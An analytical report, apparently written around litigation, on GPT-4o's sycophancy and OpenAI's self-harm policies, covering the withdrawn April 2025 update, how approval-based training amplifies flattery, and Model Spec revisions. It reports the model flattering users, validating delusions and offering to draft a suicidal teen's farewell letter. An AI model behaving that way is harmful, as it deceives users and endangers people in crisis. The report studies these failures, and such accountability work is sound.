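Edelson PC allege, without citing a document, that OpenAI "understands that capturing users' emotional reliance means market dominance". They point out that the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year, but investors had many reasons to value OpenAI more highly in that period.

Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not aim to hold people's attention. It said it cared more about whether users got what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It also admitted that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

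In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also hoped that satisfied users would subscribe "for the long haul". By these measures, which also track engagement, someone who confides in ChatGPT every night because they have stopped talking to their friends is as much a success as someone who uses it every day at work. OpenAI therefore denied pursuing long sessions, but not wanting frequent ones. The post also describes the company's aims in August 2025, which may have been different when it designed GPT-4o.

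Many users wanted a human-like ChatGPT. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that month, people complained that OpenAI had disrupted their relationship with the chatbot. Taipei Times (2025) quoted one user who credited the old version with getting them through very hard times and praised its "warmth and understanding that felt human". OpenAI could have made ChatGPT human-like simply because people liked it.

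Altman gave that reason on 14 October 2025, in a post that Edelson PC reproduce. He announced a version of ChatGPT that would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. He wrote that it would be very human-like or act like a friend, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". The lawyers see the post as proof that OpenAI still puts engagement first. The post confirms that the company can make ChatGPT more or less like a friend. Altman's denial about motive deserves limited weight because he was already being sued.

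There may also have been little practical difference between giving people what they want and increasing usage, because the same features do both. A company that chooses between versions of a model by how much users like them, or how often they return, can end up with one that fosters dependence even if nobody there intended it.

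## How GPT-4o became sycophantic, and the April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of the mistake, and in both it blamed the weight it had given to users' approval. Seven months later, The New York Times described the argument inside the company before the update's release. These accounts explain how a chatbot can become sycophantic because users like flattery, even if its makers don't intend it. The update came eleven months after the launch that the lawsuits challenge.

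### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, describes post-training in two steps. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

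People can't score every reply in a training run, so developers commonly use human ratings to train a second program, called a reward model. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. After training on many such choices, the reward model can give any reply a score that predicts how raters would judge it. In a widely used version, the difference between two scores corresponds to the share of raters who would prefer the higher-scoring reply. A difference of zero means an even split, and a difference of 0.405 means that 60% would prefer the higher-scoring one.

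In the next stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, which can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed an idealised form of this training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their analysis, the probability of a reply after training is proportional to p × e^(βr), where p is its probability before training, r is its score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

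Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and an untrained model would flatter the user in 30% of its replies and be candid in the other 70%. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering reply, its score is 0.405 higher. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5:

| Strength of training (β) | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 76% |

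The raters preferred flattery only 60% of the time, but the strongest training in the table produces a model that flatters about 75% of the time.

The same formula makes a model more candid when raters prefer candour, so the result depends largely on how often they do. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably X. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

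They also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The percentages may differ for OpenAI's reward models, but the experiment supports the basic explanation.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined human preference datasets that developers use in post-training. They found that these datasets also implicitly reward sycophancy in personal advice, where there is no set of correct answers to check responses against.

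Developers can counter this by subtracting points from replies that wrongly agree with the user. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 0.405 would keep flattery at 30% however strongly training optimised for reward. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which such a penalty reduced sycophancy, so the idea was available before the April update. The penalty requires software that can reliably recognise undue agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief.

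### Adding the thumbs-up

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI had a sensible reason for this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A user who rates a reply about their own plan or quarrel is less detached than a paid rater reading about someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a model becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. The reasoning is that someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to see a reply that agrees with it as accurate.

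A second invented example shows how the new signal could change the outcome. Suppose OpenAI's main reward signal gives a candid reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.60, while the thumbs-up data give the candid reply 0.50 and the flattering one 0.90. The training uses a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight on thumbs-up data | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
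| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The flattering reply wins once the weight passes one third, although nobody has changed their opinion of either reply.

At a weight of 20%, the candid reply still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. If another training change cut the lead by a further 0.12, the flattering reply would score higher. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen the candid reply still ahead.

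OpenAI believes something like this happened. The April update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company wrote that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

Experiments confirm that people reward agreement, at least up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. People who got the approving version rated its replies 9% higher for quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also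 more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to make amends.

The other chatbot in that experiment was told to find fault, so the result doesn't establish that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) came closer to testing that in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They had about 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much of it to give away. Before some of these choices, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one the researchers had told to be more supportive. The extra support slightly lowered participants' ratings of the chatbot's usefulness, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

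People may therefore like flattery at about the level they are used to but resent much higher levels. OpenAI saw both reactions in April 2025.

### The update and its withdrawal

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

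By the reporters' account, the first sign of trouble came in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this put the behaviour "on our radar".

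Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing the next update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of the company's two accounts, says the aim was to make the model's default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". Engineers built many candidate versions and picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product.

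One candidate, which staff called HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran this check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

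Some expert testers had doubts about the update, but it had done well in OpenAI's evaluations and with users, and the company decided to release it. A week later, OpenAI wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

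Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects several other, more disturbing examples. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, GPT-4o replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user reported that after an hour of conversation, the model was insisting that the user was a messenger from God. Some of these users were probably testing the model, but someone who was really ill could have written the same messages.

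Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its shorter account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published the longer account on 2 May.

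### What the testers had said

Accounts differ on whether staff specifically raised concerns about sycophancy in this update, which matters to the lawsuits. OpenAI wrote that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that nobody had explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing of this update. It said some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

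Both accounts could be literally true if the testers used the word on Slack but not in their formal feedback. Even so, OpenAI's account makes the warning sound vaguer than the employees remember. The Slack messages should settle the matter, because they would show what the testers wrote, when, and which managers were in the channel.

The testers also had no formal way to stop the release. OpenAI said the safety tests that could block an update mostly covered harm by malicious users. It tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance but had not yet turned that research into a release test. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

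OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy much earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. But Cheng, Yu and colleagues point out that most early tests checked only whether a model agreed with a stated belief, such as a wrong answer to a factual question. A model could pass such a test and still tell a distressed user that everyone else was to blame.

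The debate over HH is also the best evidence so far that usage influenced ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI's tests measured whether people came back, a flattering version did well, and the company released it despite the doubts of the team responsible for tone. This doesn't establish the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI set out to create dependence, but it is in some tension with the company's statement three months later that it did not aim to hold people's attention.

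OpenAI kept usage as a goal afterwards. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a linked memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Neither OpenAI nor the Times names the person who approved HH. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed that person's identity among its open questions, along with what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the update.

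### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that the restored version, which dated from late March and was known to staff as GG, was "more balanced". Altman had already complained publicly that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI did not want to restore an even earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding.

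If they are right, OpenAI restored a version that its chief executive considered too sycophantic and made it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. This may help the plaintiffs more than the April update does, because HH was in general use for only a few days, while GG was in use before and after it.

Tech Justice Law, writing on behalf of Kristie Carrier, blames the April update for a change in the replies her daughter Alice received. But the lawyers' first example dates from 21 April, three days before OpenAI began the general release. In it, GPT-4o told Alice that if her girlfriend's mother was angry, "that's on her". Unless Alice was among the few people in the A/B tests, that reply came from an earlier version. The example therefore supports an argument about GG better than it supports the lawyers' argument about the April update.

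*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from May 2025, likewise argued that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while and that the update had made this much worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Their newspaper count can't establish how common such cases were or whether a particular version caused them.

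OpenAI was in a poor position to know either. According to the Times, its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Raines' lawyers allege that internal reports recorded a steep rise in such conversations, which seems to conflict with the Times's account. Automated filters may have flagged individual messages, as the lawyers say they did in Adam's chats, without anyone adding up the results.

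### GPT-4o against other models

Several research groups have measured GPT-4o's sycophancy, though mostly in versions other than the ones in dispute.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues compared eight models with human advisers in May 2025. On 3,027 open-ended personal questions, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, against 22% for people. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, against 60% for people.

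The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models found no fault in 42% of cases on average (range 18% to 65%). One writer had left bags of rubbish on a branch in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often eleven models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than people. In the final version, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the overall figure at 49%.

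These averages cover all the models and show that sycophancy was a problem for the whole industry. That helps OpenAI more on the question of whether GPT-4o was unusually bad than on whether it was safe. Both groups used GPT-4o to judge most of the replies, after checking its judgments against those of human raters.

Conlon and Schwardmann made the widest comparison. They wrote 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, in which a user leans one way or the other, and sent them to GPT-4o, the newer GPT-5.2 and 102 other models from 17 companies. Another model then counted the considerations in each reply that supported the user's leaning and those that opposed it.

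Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, averaged together, were more sycophantic than 73.5% of the others, but the figure doesn't show how GPT-4o ranked on its own.

| Study | Version of GPT-4o | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Yu and colleagues | No date in the list of models | Seven other models and human advice |
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | 20 November 2024 | Ten other models and human advice |
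| Conlon and Schwardmann | "GPT-4o", through OpenAI's interface for developers | GPT-5.2 and 102 other models |

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the chatbot's slanted advice did not push people towards extremes. Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the opposite. The result is a reason for less alarm about sycophancy in general. But these were three-minute conversations about economic choices, so they provide little evidence about the effects on a suicidal person who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

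Measurements of this kind may also miss what ordinary users saw. Researchers often test models through the developer interface, where they can set the instructions themselves, but OpenAI released the April update in ChatGPT. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two routes for four newer models and reports that social sycophancy differs between them. Conlon and Schwardmann reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by writing instructions that imitated ChatGPT's style.

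None of these studies compared the GPT-4o of May 2024 with its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, so they don't show whether the launch version was more sycophantic. The closest evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that the first few language models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but that sycophancy hasn't changed significantly since 2024. Researchers could compare the two models directly by sending both the same 60 messages, if OpenAI still has the models.

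### From April 2025 back to May 2024

The April 2025 update is a documented case of what the plaintiffs allege about the May 2024 launch. OpenAI released the update despite doubts from its own experts and admitted that this was wrong, so these facts don't depend on unnamed sources. But the testers in April said that the model felt off, whereas staff in May 2024 reportedly wanted more time to test for catastrophic risks. That OpenAI ignored its experts about flattery in 2025 doesn't prove that it received a safety warning a year earlier.

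Tech Justice Law stretches OpenAI's admission that it "did not fully account" for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The lawyers quote it as proof that GPT-4o "was engineered to deliver performative, sycophantic responses" and that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing". But OpenAI was writing about one update and admitting that it had overlooked something, which supports a claim of carelessness much better than a claim of intent.

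OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the launch, each with new post-training, which makes it even harder to infer the launch version's behavior from later versions. If the company's primary reward signal did hold sycophancy in check until the spring of 2025, the launch version was probably less sycophantic than GG or HH. The Carrier lawyers' account of Alice's 2024 chats is consistent with this.

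OpenAI has admitted that its release process had no sycophancy test in April 2025, so it almost certainly had none in May 2024 either, as the GPT-4o system card suggested. Management is therefore unlikely to have seen a bad sycophancy result and ignored it.

OpenAI said it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If those discussions began before the launch on 13 May 2024, they might contain the warning that the plaintiffs have so far been unable to produce, but they are irrelevant to the launch if they began with the emails of March 2025.

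OpenAI also explained its oversight. It wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it "didn't see as much even a year ago", and that this had not been a primary focus. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in the same month a year earlier, so it was in effect describing a use it had failed to anticipate at launch.

Some OpenAI staff had anticipated the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 the company's researchers looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and found users who depended on these friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology responded to questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack, and some thought adults should be free to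 use such an app. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested a much older model, and she did not describe a warning about GPT-4o. But her tests make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody there could have expected lonely or suicidal people to confide in its chatbot.

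## The change in self-harm instructions five days before launch

On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which included instructions for answering people who mention suicide. The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, say OpenAI used the document to drop a rule that had protected these users by requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. They say the new instructions required ChatGPT to stay in the conversation.

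The argument in their amended complaint has three parts:

1. OpenAI replaced a duty to refuse with a duty to keep talking, because refusals got in the way of engagement.
2. The rush to launch GPT-4o left contradictions in the new rules. ChatGPT had to refuse requests about suicide, but could not ask users what they intended.
3. In February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI revised the Spec and took self-harm off its list of disallowed content.

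The first part may be a later addition, because Hendrix's August 2025 summary of the original complaint covers the rushed launch but not a discarded refusal rule. The amended complaint is also inconsistent. The lawyers write in one paragraph that the Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", in another that OpenAI used the Spec to eliminate the duty to refuse, and in a third that OpenAI removed the duty in February 2025.

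The first two statements are compatible if refusing a request for harmful content is different from refusing to talk about suicide at all, and much of the dispute depends on that difference.

### The three documents

The lawyers rely on guidelines from July 2022, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which is the revision of 12 February 2025.

| | July 2022 | 8 May 2024 | 12 February 2025 |
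|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | To "encourage or enable self-harm" | To "encourage or enable self-harm" |
| Users in distress | Not addressed in the passage the lawyers cite | Let them feel "heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources where applicable | Be "supportive, empathetic, and understanding"; always advise immediate help if danger is imminent |
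| Leaving the conversation | Not addressed in that passage | The assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" | It "should never change or quit the conversation" |

### What the 2022 guidelines covered

OpenAI wrote the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* some months before it released ChatGPT. The disputed passage covers requests for "inappropriate content". It lists seven kinds, including hate, self-harm and malware, and suggests a refusal such as "I can't answer that".

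Edelson PC conclude that ChatGPT had to "categorically refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm", but the passage doesn't go that far. Someone who writes that they want to die is not asking for content that promotes self-harm. The same list includes content that "promotes or glorifies violence", which doesn't mean that ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss a war. Fortune (2023) also described the passage as applying when users request inappropriate content.

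The lawyers' reading has some support, however. "Depicts" is broad enough that a cautious reader might apply it to a chat in which a user describes hurting themselves. OpenAI also made an exception for "sex education and wellness" under adult content, but none for supportive talk under self-harm.

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that human reviewers also followed the guidelines when rating possible replies for post-training. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't have and failed to refuse when it should have, so the refusals were not the "absolute" hard stops that the lawyers describe.

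OpenAI published only the part of its guidelines on political and controversial topics. The unpublished part may have included instructions for users in crisis, which could support either side of the dispute.

It is also unclear how long OpenAI used the 2022 guidelines. Edelson PC says it used them until May 2024, but OpenAI wrote that it had based parts of the new Spec on documents it had already used in training. The instruction to stay in the conversation could therefore be older than the Spec.

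Old chats might settle whether ChatGPT changed in the way the Raines' lawyers allege. Alice Carrier, for example, was already telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in January 2024, according to her mother's lawyers. If ChatGPT flatly refused to discuss them until early May and then began to respond with sympathy, that would be good evidence of the change.

### Whether the 2024 rules contradicted each other

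In the 2024 Spec, OpenAI distinguished rules, which users and developers could not override, from defaults, which they could. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a rule. The instruction not to quit the conversation was a default, and the next sentence in the Spec referred back to the rule. Edelson PC quote the default but stop just before that sentence.

The lawyers also write that OpenAI banned encouraging self-harm "only after instructing it to remain in the conversation no matter what". In the Spec, the ban comes first and takes priority. The lawyers added the words "no matter what".

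A model can follow both instructions by declining to give dangerous information while continuing to talk. OpenAI included an example of this in the 2025 revision, in which a user asks about ways to die and the assistant refuses, gives a crisis line and ends by offering to listen.

The dates are a problem for the other alleged contradiction. Edelson PC says the rushed timeline produced a Spec that instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users to clarify their intent. The 2024 Spec did include the first instruction, but it also instructed the assistant to ask clarifying questions when a request was "markedly unclear".

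The ban on asking about intent appears in the February 2025 revision, nine months after the launch, so haste in May 2024 can't explain it. OpenAI put the ban in the section on illicit behaviour, where the examples concern bombs and shooting someone, and dealt with self-harm under a separate heading.

A stronger criticism is that the instructions were incomplete. In the passages on self-harm and mental health, OpenAI did not explain what the model should do if a user brought up suicide night after night, or if the conversation itself was making things worse. Staying in the conversation is sensible after one frightening message but riskier over hundreds.

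### What changed in February 2025

Edelson PC are right that self-harm does not appear under "Do not generate disallowed content" in the 2025 revision. In 2024, OpenAI put the self-harm ban beside its rule on dangerous information, such as instructions for chemical and biological weapons. In 2025, it moved dangerous information under the new "disallowed" heading and self-harm to a chapter called "Take extra care in risky situations".

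The lawyers infer that OpenAI "no longer treated those subjects as categorically prohibited". But the chapter includes a section headed "Do not encourage self-harm", which OpenAI marked "Platform", its highest level of authority. Neither users nor developers can override instructions at that level. The lawyers say OpenAI protected copyright more strictly, but its copyright instructions have the same level.

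They quote "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" as the weaker replacement, but that phrase is the heading of a neighbouring section about dangers such as gas leaks. They do mention the self-harm ban, which they dismiss as a safeguard that OpenAI knew was ineffective.

Some of the other changes help the plaintiffs more. In 2024 the assistant "should not" quit the conversation, and in 2025 OpenAI strengthened this to "should never". It also loosened the advice on getting help. In 2024 the assistant was to encourage users to seek support and, where applicable, provide crisis resources. In 2025 it was to encourage them gently, praise their positive behaviour "and/or" provide the resources. Read literally, the 2025 wording allows the assistant to offer praise instead of crisis resources, unless the user is in imminent danger.

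This guidance on mental health had only "User" authority, so a user could explicitly override it. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now, described scripts circulating online that people use to tell a chatbot to act as a therapist and never refer them to professionals. Under the 2025 Spec, such a script could arguably switch off the general encouragement to seek help, but not the ban on enabling self-harm or the duty to advise immediate help in an emergency.

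Edelson PC link the revision to changes in Adam's use of ChatGPT. They say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But they also say ChatGPT had begun discussing suicide methods with him by January, before the revision. The increases could also reflect Adam's worsening condition or OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o in those months.

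### How far the Spec describes the model

Edelson PC writes that the 2024 Model Spec "reprogrammed ChatGPT to continue conversations". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes the Spec as a first draft. In the Spec itself, OpenAI wrote, "We have not yet used the Model Spec in its current form." OpenAI intended it to guide the researchers and data labellers who create training examples.

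OpenAI had not yet used the text on 8 May, so it is unlikely to have shaped the model that the company launched on 13 May. The older training documents behind the text may have shaped the model, but the lawyers do not quote them and may not have them.

OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 revision that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says models can differ from the Spec because training can lag behind a new version, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or miss unusual situations. A model can also behave well in training and differently elsewhere. OpenAI said it usually writes the Spec to describe the behaviour it wants up to three months ahead. On that schedule, the February 2025 changes might or might not have reached GPT-4o before Adam's death on 11 April.

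Other companies have a similar problem. *SpecEval* (2025), a study that tests models against their developers' published rules, reports significant gaps between the two.

Adam's chats also show how far GPT-4o could depart from the Spec. In April 2025, when he told ChatGPT he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong, ChatGPT offered to help him write them a farewell letter. Edelson PC says the reply followed OpenAI's framework exactly, because it acknowledged his feelings, reassured him and kept him talking.

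But OpenAI had also banned enabling self-harm and normalising harmful behaviour, and this reply did both. This may be because GPT-4o learned these limits less well than the warm manner OpenAI wanted.

This failure also occurred outside Adam's case. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and, with little prompting, got ChatGPT to write suicide letters. The researchers published their findings in August 2025, more than a year after OpenAI first put the ban in the Spec.

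The gap between the Spec and the model also weakens OpenAI's position. If the published text cannot prove that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to stay in conversations about suicide, it is also not proof that OpenAI effectively trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Internal documents would be better evidence. Describing its later work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI said it used detailed guides, called "taxonomies", that set out good and bad replies and help it train its models. If OpenAI had similar guides for self-harm in 2023 and 2024, comparing the versions would show what it changed.

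### Whether the launch date shaped the wording

Edelson PC allege that the rushed launch forced OpenAI to "truncate" its work on the Spec. They cite no source, and the only connection they offer is the five-day gap. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI accepted public comments on the draft until 22 May, nine days after the launch. This weakens the idea that the company was finishing a rulebook for GPT-4o.

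Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* argued that a developer should write a document like the Model Spec before turning a model into a product, and that the order of events felt "rushed". The remark concerned how companies build AI in general, and it fits the view that OpenAI wrote the Spec after shaping its models.

The lawyers also say that OpenAI deliberately removed the refusal rule to increase engagement, and that it wrote the rules in such haste that nobody had time to check them. These accusations of intent and carelessness are hard to reconcile, though each could be true of different sentences in the instructions.

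The Spec's drafting history could show which explanation is closer to the truth. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that any employee can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and that dozens have contributed text. If the process was the same in 2024, someone may have recorded why the instruction not to quit was included. A comment about session length would support the plaintiffs, while a concern that quitting would make suicidal people feel rejected would support OpenAI.

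### What clinicians recommend

Edelson PC argue that the safest response would often have been to end the exchange and direct Adam to real help. They cite an open letter to OpenAI that a group of clinicians published on 17 September 2025. The clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by telling the user that it isn't human and can't give them the help they need, then directing them to someone they trust or, in the US, to the 988 crisis line.

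OpenAI's policy conflicted with this advice. One of the February 2025 Spec's examples of a bad reply to a suicidal user begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and goes on to recommend a crisis line. This is close to what the clinicians wanted ChatGPT to write.

But the clinicians probably did not want ChatGPT to write this and then end the conversation. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Whiteside, whose coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience wrote what appears to be the same letter. She said chatbots should block information about methods every time and repeat that they are machines. In an acute crisis, she wanted the chatbot to offer a connection to 988 and suggest ways to lower stress while the person was on the line.

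She reasons that suicidal crises are usually brief and narrow a person's thinking, so help with the next ten minutes can save a life. She wanted chatbots to serve as "bridges" to other people, which is a more demanding standard than either refusal or open-ended conversation.

The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, takes a similar position. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls on companies to block content about methods and to redirect users to real help every time. The charity also wants chatbots to reset or pause in high-risk conversations and late at night. But it criticised platforms for responding to young people who show warning signs by "abandoning or shutting them out", and said disclaimers and redirects were not enough.

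Some research supports the concern about withdrawal. Brand, Amaro and Rousmaniere, of Sentio University, worked with therapists to assess how a freely available language model responded to signs of suicide risk. As the signs became stronger, the model invited less dialogue, which goes against good clinical practice and may feel like abandonment. They tested a different model from GPT-4o and did not show that a more talkative chatbot would be safer.

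Ateev Mehrotra, who co-wrote a 2025 study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, complained to Fortune that they mostly put the problem "right back on the person" by giving a hotline number and stopping there. His study did not test longer conversations like those in which Adam's case went wrong.

Other clinicians are more worried about the chatbot continuing the conversation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that someone who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, the woman in that report, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother believes that confiding in ChatGPT kept her daughter from telling anyone else. A British counsellor wrote in an article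 for BACP, a professional association for therapists, that a chatbot can sound caring but bears no responsibility if its words make things worse.

If Sophie's mother is right, a sympathetic conversation can do harm even when every reply is acceptable, because it replaces a conversation with a person. Neither the ban on enabling self-harm nor a crisis number would prevent this.

*Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an article on the suicide prevention website Speaking of Suicide, describes people who credit ChatGPT with saving their lives and argues that chatbots could reach many people who avoid professional help. These accounts come only from survivors, so they cannot show how often such conversations help, but they are a reason not to assume that a blanket refusal would be harmless.

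OpenAI gives a similar reason for continuing the conversation. In its August 2025 post, it wrote that it trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings, steer them towards help and refuse to help with self-harm. In a later statement on community safety, OpenAI described its goals as avoiding harm, calming the situation and guiding people to real-world support. A chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide has less chance to calm the situation or guide the person to support.

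Meta chose a stricter policy for teenagers. DRG News (2025) reported in September that Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers and directing these users to expert resources instead. So at least one large company considered refusal workable for users of Adam's age, though the report gives no evidence that refusal made them safer.

Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other organisations, found that they lacked agreement on many important questions about suicide and self-harm. In its overview of current practice, it lists six common types of response, from crisis-line referrals to calming techniques, and notes that long conversations remain difficult for all of them.

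OpenAI's case for keeping ChatGPT in conversation with a suicidal user is also weakest when the conversation is long. The policy could help only if ChatGPT kept refusing dangerous requests for as long as the person kept talking, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. If OpenAI knew this when it set the policy, it could have kept the supportive first reply and then had a person take over or paused the chat when the danger persisted.

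## What the plaintiffs must prove, and which version of GPT-4o is at issue

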